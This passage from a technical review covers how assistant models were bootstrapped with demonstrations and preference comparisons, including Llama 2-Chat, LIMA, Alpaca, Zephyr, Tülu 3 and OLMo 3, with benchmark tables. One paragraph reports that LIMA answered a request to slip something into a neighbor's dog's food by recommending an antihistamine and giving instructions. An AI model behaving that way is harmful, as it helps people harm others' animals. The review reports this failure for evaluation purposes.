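A common objection to all three methods is that a model cannot teach itself what it does not know. Li and colleagues' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, support this. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA 65B answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and Humpback answered 59.0%. But the original LLaMA reached 63.4% when its prompt included five solved questions. Fine-tuning made the model's knowledge easier to use, and these results don't show that it added any.

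*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a more general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires most of its abilities while learning to predict text, so a few good demonstrations are enough to bring them out. Humpback's results only partly fit this hypothesis, because models kept improving as Li and colleagues added high-quality pairs and had not leveled off at 40,000. Bringing out existing abilities can evidently take more than a few thousand examples.

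Missing knowledge is a lesser problem for starting a preference loop, because the first policy mainly needs to answer in a usable form. A few thousand human-written demonstrations would not fill large gaps in its knowledge either. A more serious risk is that the model reinforces its existing weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expected smaller gains on tasks that are rare in the base model's training text, and they worried that repeated self-training could amplify stereotypes.

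### Assistant text in pretraining data

GPT-3's training text predates ChatGPT and similar assistants. People have since posted many assistants' answers on the web, where developers collect text for new base models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to the training data of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but some of the web pages in that data contained many answers by OpenAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for Llama or Mistral either, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text.

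These pages act as hidden demonstrations, because a base model learns to predict ChatGPT's answers on them much as it would in SFT. If a recent base model follows instructions after little or no further training, that ability may therefore come partly from the work of people who labeled data for another company's assistant. The same may be true of the good results that later base models achieved with URIAL's three example answers.

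The effect of these pages is hard to measure, partly because most developers do not release their training text. Lambert describes a related problem, in which test questions leak into training data. Such leaks are hard to prove, and he thinks they substantially complicate many early studies that applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models.

Some methods that claim to need no human data openly depend on a model already trained as an assistant. *FANNO* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2024) creates demonstrations without existing annotated data, but it uses Mistral's official instruction-tuned model to write the instructions and answers.

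The dependence is harder to judge in Shen, Chen and colleagues' *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025), which starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and uses no seed data. The method treats every paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer. One copy of the model writes answers to the questions, and a second copy learns to recover the original questions from those answers. The second copy then writes questions for the answer paragraphs, and the first learns to recover the original answers from those questions.

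On how-to articles from WikiHow, this raised the base model's average score on four benchmarks from 47.1 to 51.1. Backtranslation with seed data reached at most 49.6, and training on the full set of pairs completed by GPT-4o mini reached 51.0. But in the first round, the base model has to answer questions from a simple prompt before any fine-tuning, which GPT-3 mostly failed to do. Llama 3.1 may be able to do it because its training text included assistants' answers, although it is also a newer model trained on far more text. In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, half of the raw paragraphs were answers by GPT-4.

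Models trained only on old documents avoid most of this uncertainty. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter base model on English text from before 1931. For its first demonstrations, they turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other books with a regular structure into instructions and answers. They then generated new prompts and trained the model with DPO, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. Claude's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

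The initial 2.0 suggests that training on the old books produced a weak first policy, but that its answers differed enough for comparisons to improve it. Using Claude as the judge also introduced modern habits, and an earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this training. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own base models as judges instead of Claude.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) kept modern text out of the answers more strictly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on text from 1700 to 1913 and used a form of instruction backtranslation. Each answer could contain only words from its historical source passage and a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote instructions for the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The historical model learned from these to write instructions for other answers. Another model then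 filtered the results, leaving 287,860 pairs. Luo and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models perform about as well as other historical models whose training relied more on modern assistants.

Both projects show that a base model can learn to follow instructions without having read assistant transcripts, but both used Claude. Self-Instruct's original experiment is the cleaner example because GPT-3 predates such assistants and wrote all the new demonstrations itself.

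Researchers could now measure the effect of modern web text more directly by fine-tuning the two base models in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* on the same demonstrations. The second model has the same architecture as the first and used the same amount of training computation, but Levine and colleagues trained it on modern web pages. The comparison would not isolate the effect of assistant transcripts, because the two training collections also differ in other ways. Levine and colleagues have published comparisons of the models' knowledge, language understanding, arithmetic and programming, but not of how quickly each model learns to follow instructions.

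## Llama 2-Chat: public datasets first, paid annotation second

OpenAI and Anthropic had to produce much of their first data themselves. By 2023, other developers could download instructions with answers, as well as human comparisons of answers. Meta used both kinds of public data to start Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its Llama 2 base models, while its paid annotators were still producing their own. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes which of the public data Meta later replaced and which it kept.

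### From millions of public examples to 27,540

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with a public instruction collection, a successor to the FLAN data that OpenAI had tried on GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues found that much of the public data lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation, so they paid annotators to write both prompts and answers. One annotator, for example, asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, and then wrote the poem.

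The researchers set aside millions of public examples and used a much smaller commissioned set instead. They report that results improved notably but give no figures. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

To check the quality of this data, Meta compared the annotators' answers with those of the model trained on the commissioned data, examining 180 examples by hand. The model's answers were often competitive. The check was small and informal, but because of it Meta spent more of its annotation budget on comparisons. Once a model writes about as well as its annotators, each new demonstration teaches it less for the same price, but the annotators can still judge which of its answers is better.

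Touvron and colleagues add that annotators differ widely in how well they write, and a model trained to imitate them learns the whole range. If one demonstration in ten is careless, the model will tend to write carelessly about as often. Preference training makes careless answers rarer.

Many of the researchers initially preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration gives the model a target for every token rather than a single choice between answers. They changed their minds partly because reinforcement learning proved cheaper and faster. For safety training, they switched entirely to comparisons after collecting a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

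### A million and a half borrowed comparisons

Meta trained its first reward models on public comparisons while it collected its own. By the end of the project, it had the following data:

| Source | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 240 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 88 |
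| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 74,882 | 1.0 | 139 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 | 46 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 110 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 189 |
| All borrowed sets | 1,502,812 | | |
| Meta's own | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 234 |

About 69% of the comparisons from public datasets came from Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers. Only Anthropic's data included conversations with several turns. Workers had chosen between two replies from an early assistant. Some of those replies came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so Meta's starting point depended slightly on earlier preference training.

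For Meta's own comparisons, annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to make the two answers differ more. Annotators then marked the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure".

The reward model's training used these ratings through a margin m in the pairwise loss:

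−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%, with most of the gain on clear-cut pairs.

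Meta's annotators delivered 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. After the first batch, the borrowed comparisons in the table would have outnumbered Meta's by about 270 to 1. By the ninth batch, Meta's total had passed the combined total of the borrowed sets other than Stack Exchange, but it never reached the roughly 1.5 million comparisons in all the borrowed sets.

### Why Meta needed fresh comparisons every week

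Llama 2-Chat's answers changed with each version, so Meta kept the reward model accurate by collecting comparisons between the latest models' answers before training the next version. Meta also included the previous version's answers in the next round of annotation, which showed at no extra cost whether the new version was better.

Touvron and colleagues tested their final reward models and several alternatives on held-out comparisons. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which the model's choice matched the human's.

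| Judge | Meta, helpfulness | Meta, safety | Anthropic, helpfulness | OpenAI, summaries | Stanford, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 54.7 | 75.7 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

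The two public reward models did little better than chance on Meta's comparisons, and SteamSHP-XL did worse than chance on safety. Policies trained with either model would have received very noisy rewards.

Only part of this gap comes from the borrowed training data. Meta's test pairs were also harder, since its own helpfulness model scored 80.0% on the Reddit pairs and 63.2% on Meta's. That model was right on 80.7% of the pairs where annotators had marked one response "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Such near-ties became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved. The public reward models were also built on different, smaller language models. Training the same Llama model on public comparisons alone would be a cleaner test.

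Meta kept the public comparisons in its training data even after collecting more than a million of its own. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from them and thought they might stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Public comparisons and Meta's safety data together made up about half of the final helpfulness reward model's training mixture.

Llama 2-Chat's training set aside the public demonstrations but kept the public comparisons, probably because the two influence the policy differently. The policy imitates the style of its demonstrations directly, but a Stack Exchange comparison can teach a reward model to recognize a clear explanation without making the policy write like a forum user.

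Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat on human preferences. In tests with about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the final 70-billion-parameter version to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties. The prompts did not cover coding or reasoning. For the rejection-sampling stages, Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70-billion-parameter model's best answers.

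### LIMA's thousand demonstrations

Touvron and colleagues compared their preference for a small, clean dataset to the approach Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had taken earlier that year in *LIMA*. Zhou's team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

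LIMA's prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers took only top-ranked Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and removed any that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. LIMA therefore relied on human comparisons, in the form of votes, to choose what the model would imitate.

As with InstructGPT's SFT model, LIMA's answers kept improving after its error on held-out text had begun to rise. Zhou and colleagues had no reward model to help them choose a checkpoint, so they read answers to 50 prompts and picked one from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data. This method is practical for a developer who has no comparisons yet.

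Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also usually beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 88% met the request and 50% were excellent. If "excellent" is the standard, LIMA succeeds about half the time, which is the rate that yields the most informative pairs. It would probably have been a good first policy for everyday requests.

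LIMA was less reliable on harmful prompts. Thirteen of its training examples showed a full or partial refusal, and it answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. But when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and gave instructions.

In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by 0.5 points. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made little difference. A few examples of a missing format could matter much more, as when adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples raised the share of excellent replies in extended chats from 45% to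 76%.

These results do not show how many demonstrations preference training needs. LIMA had no preference stage, and Meta did not report results for a version of Llama 2-Chat trained with 1,000 demonstrations instead of 27,540.

### Does supervised fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that further training of a base model mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

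*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested this hypothesis on tasks with correct answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on growing numbers of examples and sorted its mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands.

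They also trained one copy on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new problems, the LIMA copy was right 14.7% of the time and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%.

The second result casts doubt on using preferences to measure whether a small dataset is enough, at least for math. It also points to a risk in starting the preference loop this way, because a judge that prefers a chatty wrong answer to a terse correct one will supply many comparisons that train the reward model to favor wrong answers.

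Later debate is partly about what "superficial" should mean. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines it roughly as what a model can learn by changing only its output layer. By that definition, superficial knowledge accounts for much of alignment, especially in safety and avoiding toxic text, but not all.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failures do not show that a task requires much new information. They measure that information by the length of a computer program:

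C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on task T ≥ δ }

Here θ is the model's weights, which the program P can use without adding to its length, and δ is the required score. P can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or changes to the weights, so the same scale applies to both URIAL's prompt and LIMA's dataset. The hypothesis is then that, given a base model, short programs can reach high scores on many difficult tasks.

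Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly helped. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, however, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. These lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible program, because no general method can find it.

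The hypothesis therefore holds up better as a claim about how easily a base model becomes useful than about how good it can get. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is still that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. So a small set of general demonstrations may be enough for a first policy that handles everyday requests, but math and code also require examples of those tasks or a base model that already solves some of the problems.

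### Seed data from volunteers and employees

People who are not professional annotators can write a few thousand demonstrations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset written and rated by more than 13,500 volunteers. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form more than 10,000 conversation trees, in which one message can have several alternative replies.

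A tree can supply all three missing inputs. The opening message is a prompt, a highly rated reply is a demonstration, and two replies with different ratings form a comparison. People wrote the replies, so the comparisons are still off-distribution for a new policy. Researchers have more often used the data for demonstrations, as in Humpback and later in self-rewarding language models.

Willison writes in *Free Dolly* that the software company Databricks recruited 5,000 of its own employees to help produce about 15,000 requests and answers. According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, the tasks follow categories from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming, classification and summarization.

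Databricks used the data to fine-tune Dolly 2.0, a 12-billion-parameter model built on the open base model Pythia. Unlike the first Dolly's training data, the new dataset was not derived from GPT-3, and its license allowed commercial use. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that the aim was to show the model how to behave (*Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023). The dataset contains only demonstrations, so a developer who starts from it must get comparisons elsewhere.

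### A reward model in place of live labelers

Public comparisons can start the training loop, but few open projects can afford to collect new ones every week, as Meta did. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on public data, which scored new answers from the policy.

Their ten datasets contain 848,965 comparisons. People made 272,702 of them, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 made the other 576,263. The reward model began as Llama 3 8B Instruct because no other suitable checkpoint was available early in the project. Meta had already trained that checkpoint on preferences.

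The policy started from the Llama 3 8B base model. The researchers fine-tuned it on public instruction data, including ChatGPT conversations and answers written by GPT-4, and then repeated the following steps three times:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a higher temperature than the rest. (The paper gives both 8 and 16 as the number of answers.)
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst form a comparison.
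3. The researchers train the policy with DPO on all the comparisons so far, using the original SFT model as the reference.

Nobody labeled any of the new answers. Dong and colleagues suggest this can work because a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, adjusted for length) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% |
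| After DPO on a fixed public dataset | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% |
| After three rounds with the reward model | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 8.16 | 20.6% |

Training on fresh answers gave better results than ordinary DPO, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the fresh answers, because the fixed dataset also had different prompts and judgments. GPT models judge these benchmarks and also supplied about two-thirds of the reward model's training labels, which may have raised the scores.

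The policy's answers stayed on-distribution from round to round, but the reward model was never trained on them, so its errors could accumulate. The researchers found that repeated rounds amplified a bias toward long answers. A small length penalty cut the average Arena-Hard answer from 656 to 382 tokens. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1%.

The choice of public comparisons also mattered. With UltraRM-13B, another public reward model, the same procedure reached only 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, less than DPO on the fixed dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the difference to UltraRM being worse at judging reasoning and favoring long answers more strongly. They trained their own reward model on more comparisons about math, code and safety, and on some datasets in which the preferred answers were shorter.

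## Alpaca, Zephyr and OLMo 3: first data taken from another model

Many public datasets contain answers and judgments from existing assistants, such as the GPT-4 comparisons used to train Dong and colleagues' reward model. Most open projects now deliberately choose a teacher model that has already been through preference training and have it write the demonstrations, judge the answers, or both.

### Alpaca

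Self-Instruct had GPT-3 write its own training data. Three months later, in March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified that procedure and used a better model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write the data. The model produced 52,000 instructions with answers from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks. The Stanford researchers then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them.

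The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five students on the team compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's on requests such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

The tie surprised the researchers, and it overstates how much Alpaca had learned. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974. It also learned from text-davinci-003 to give short answers.

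Alpaca never went through preference training. It gave other developers a cheap first policy, but they still needed comparisons.

### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the comparisons from a teacher as well. Their team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started from the Mistral 7B base model and worked in three steps:

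1. They fine-tuned Mistral on UltraChat, a set of conversations that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated.
2. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 prompts with answers from four models each. GPT-4 had scored every answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the researchers drew the rejected one at random from the other three.
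3. They trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

A model trained on all 1.47 million UltraChat conversations capitalized words wrongly and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The researchers therefore corrected the capitalization and filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations.

Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. But GPT-4 grades the answers on MT-Bench, and it had also scored the answers used to train Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors models trained on its output. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at math and coding.

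### What happened without supervised fine-tuning

Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral without some of the steps. This is one of the few direct tests of whether training on comparisons alone can turn a base model into an assistant.

| Training of the Mistral base model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
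| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The model trained only with DPO did badly because it had not learned when to end its turn, not because it lacked the knowledge to answer. When asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place, it correctly answered second place, then repeatedly printed the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

This is probably because DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers compare. In UltraFeedback, other assistants wrote both answers, and both ended properly, so the model learned almost nothing about stopping from the comparison. SFT, by contrast, directly trains the model to produce the marker that ends an answer.

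The pairs would have been more useful if some of the answers had come from Mistral, because an answer that stopped could then have been preferred to one that ran on. OpenAI's 2019 experiments started GPT-2 on comparisons between its own answers. The Zephyr result is therefore strong evidence against starting a base model only on comparisons between other models' answers, but weaker evidence about comparisons between its own. The table also has no row for unmodified Mistral, so it does not show whether DPO alone helped.

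The other rows show that the same data can help or hurt a model depending on how a developer uses it. Training the fine-tuned model to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to others made it better. The gain on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error after one pass through the pairs, but three passes raised the win rate to 90.6%.

### Tülu 3

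The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, published a detailed recipe for this approach. *Tulu 3* (2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and has four stages: collecting prompts, SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

The developers selected 939,344 prompts for SFT. Some came from real users and volunteers, through public datasets such as WildChat and OpenAssistant. Models wrote many of the others. To keep a model from repeating itself, the developers gave it one of about 250,000 short character descriptions each time, such as "a machine learning researcher", and asked for a math or coding problem that suited the character.

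For the comparisons, the fine-tuned Tülu model and a range of other models answered each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the answers, and the developers paired the best with a lower-scoring one. This produced 354,192 comparisons for training. The GPT-4o judging cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). At the price Lambert gives for a small contract with human labelers, human judging would have cost around fifty times as much.

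| Tülu 3 8B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Most of the improvement after SFT came from the comparisons. The same was true of the 70-billion-parameter version, whose average rose from 72.6 to 76.2 with DPO and then stayed there. Safety scores fell at each stage, so training on the comparisons partly undid the safety behavior learned from the demonstrations.

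### Delta learning: comparisons without a judge

Tülu 3's comparisons required strong models to write the answers and an even stronger one to judge them. Geng and colleagues tried to do without both. One small model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, with no check on which was better. They call this delta learning because the training signal comes from the difference, or delta, between the two answers.

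To test it, they took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, kept Tülu 3's prompts, and replaced its comparisons with their own.

| Comparisons used for DPO | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
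| Tülu 3's original comparisons | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although its chosen answers came from a model no better than Tülu itself. Even answers from a model that scored 11 points below Tülu improved Tülu by 2 points. GPT-4o, used as a judge on the best dataset, agreed with the choice based on size 80.5% of the time.

A simpler experiment shows the effect more clearly. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in the answers of a small Llama model, which wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

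### Why two mediocre answers can teach

A model trained to imitate a poor answer becomes more like it, whereas a model trained on a comparison learns what distinguishes the preferred answer from the other. Suppose two models calculate 15% of 80 and both get it wrong, but one sets out its steps and the other just states a number. Training a third model to imitate the first answer would teach it the arithmetic mistake along with the method. Training it to prefer the first answer to the second mainly teaches it to set out steps. If it is better at arithmetic than the other two, it can then work through the steps correctly and reach 12.

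Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and one direction is ideal. If α is the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the ideal, the classifier's accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. A perfect classifier has α = 1, and one that does no better than guessing has α = 0.

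A student with cosine α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, α_c, to those of a worse one, α_r. Training moves it toward the first teacher and away from the second. With the right training settings and enough dimensions, the student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ s > 0

The first term is the useful signal, and it is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are poor. In the second term, s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. If they line up, training makes the student's errors worse.

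For example, suppose a student has α₀ = 0.8 and its teachers have α_c = 0.3 and α_r = 0.1. The student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers about 60% and 53%. The useful signal is 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. If the errors point in random directions in 10 dimensions, the second term is typically about 0.2 in size, which can easily cancel the signal. In 10,000 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so the second term is typically about 0.007 and the two weak teachers will almost certainly improve the student.

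The result is encouraging because a language model has billions of parameters, but the teachers' errors are not random. Two models from the same family may share many faults with each other and with the student. Faults that both teachers share mostly cancel out of the comparison, but faults more common in the better teacher, such as long-windedness, cause trouble.

The method also fails in some cases that look favorable. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that the benefit grew with the difference in quality within a pair, then leveled off at a difference of about half a point on GPT-4o's 5-point scale. But training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers to those of the 32-billion or 14-billion version made Tülu worse. Training made both answers in these pairs less likely, which the researchers suspect is harmful when even the rejected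 answers are much better than the student's own.

Delta learning removes the need for a teacher that is better than the student, but it has not been shown to work from a true cold start. The Tülu model had already learned from demonstrations written by people and by GPT-4o, and the small Qwen and Llama models were their developers' official assistant versions.

### OLMo 3

Ai2 had already applied Tülu 3's methods to its own base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and it added delta learning for the next generation, OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main assistants built on the same base models. OLMo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and OLMo 3 Instruct answers directly. Ai2 published the training data for both, so outsiders can see which model wrote which parts.

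Think's demonstrations use about 2.3 million prompts. Two open models that reason in writing, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the answers. Where a program could check an answer, as with code, the developers kept it only if it passed.

The scores of a 7-billion-parameter version fell on every benchmark when the developers continued fine-tuning it to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a clearly better model. They then paired the same answers with others from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

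| Model | Average of 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers | 35.1 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B after SFT (development version) | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the Qwen answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. Training on the comparisons also improved the results of later reinforcement learning. In single runs, the model averaged 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 74.1 when DPO came in between.

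For Instruct, the developers first tried to update the older method, in which a GPT model judges answers from many models. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge and better models to write the answers, but the new data did no better than the previous generation's, with an average of 55.4 compared with 55.5. The likely reason is that all the answers were now good, which left a shortage of bad ones, as happens when 95% of answers are usable. To fix this, the developers included answers from weak models in every set and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and the two methods combined reached 60.4.

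Larger models write longer answers, so the chosen answers tended to be longer and the model learned to ramble. To counter this, the developers dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Scores on two of the benchmarks stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. This fits the runaway headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment, since a comparison shows the direction in which to change the model but not how far to change it.

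Two of Ai2's 2026 releases focus on base models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) tests a new architecture at 7 billion parameters, and *Introducing Olmicro*, from November, presents five models of at most 2.7 billion. SFT remains the usual first step in open recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published training stages of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the open model Apertus 1.5. All begin with SFT except OLMo 3 RL-Zero, an experimental version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

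### Where the cold start went

None of these projects had to solve the cold start, because someone else had solved it for the teacher.

| Model | Main writers of the demonstrations | Writers of the compared answers | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | – | – |
| Zephyr | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Four models per prompt | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | People and models, including GPT-4o | Tülu 3 after SFT and other models | GPT-4o |
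| OLMo 3 Think | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | Model size |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Various models, including GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and a pool of other models | Model size, or a GPT judge |

Tunstall and colleagues write that they needed no human annotation of their own for Zephyr, but people had labeled data for the OpenAI models whose outputs were used to train it. A recipe that replaces the judge with a rule about model size still depends on finished assistants, because they write the answers. A developer with no access to such models could not follow any of these recipes as written.

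Even OLMo 3 RL-Zero is only a partial exception, because its base model was trained on instructions with answers and written-out reasoning late in its original training. Ai2 included this data to prepare the model for later stages. In an early test, a base model trained on too little of this reasoning went through reinforcement learning without learning to check its answers or go back over its steps.

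### Does imitation copy only style?

A well-known objection is that a student model learns its teacher's style but not its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that imitation improved open models' style and instruction following, but that the models still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. Alpaca's 90–89 result, alongside its invented facts, is consistent with these findings.

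As with LIMA's demonstrations, this matters less for the first policy than for the later comparisons, where a judge may keep rewarding style over accuracy.

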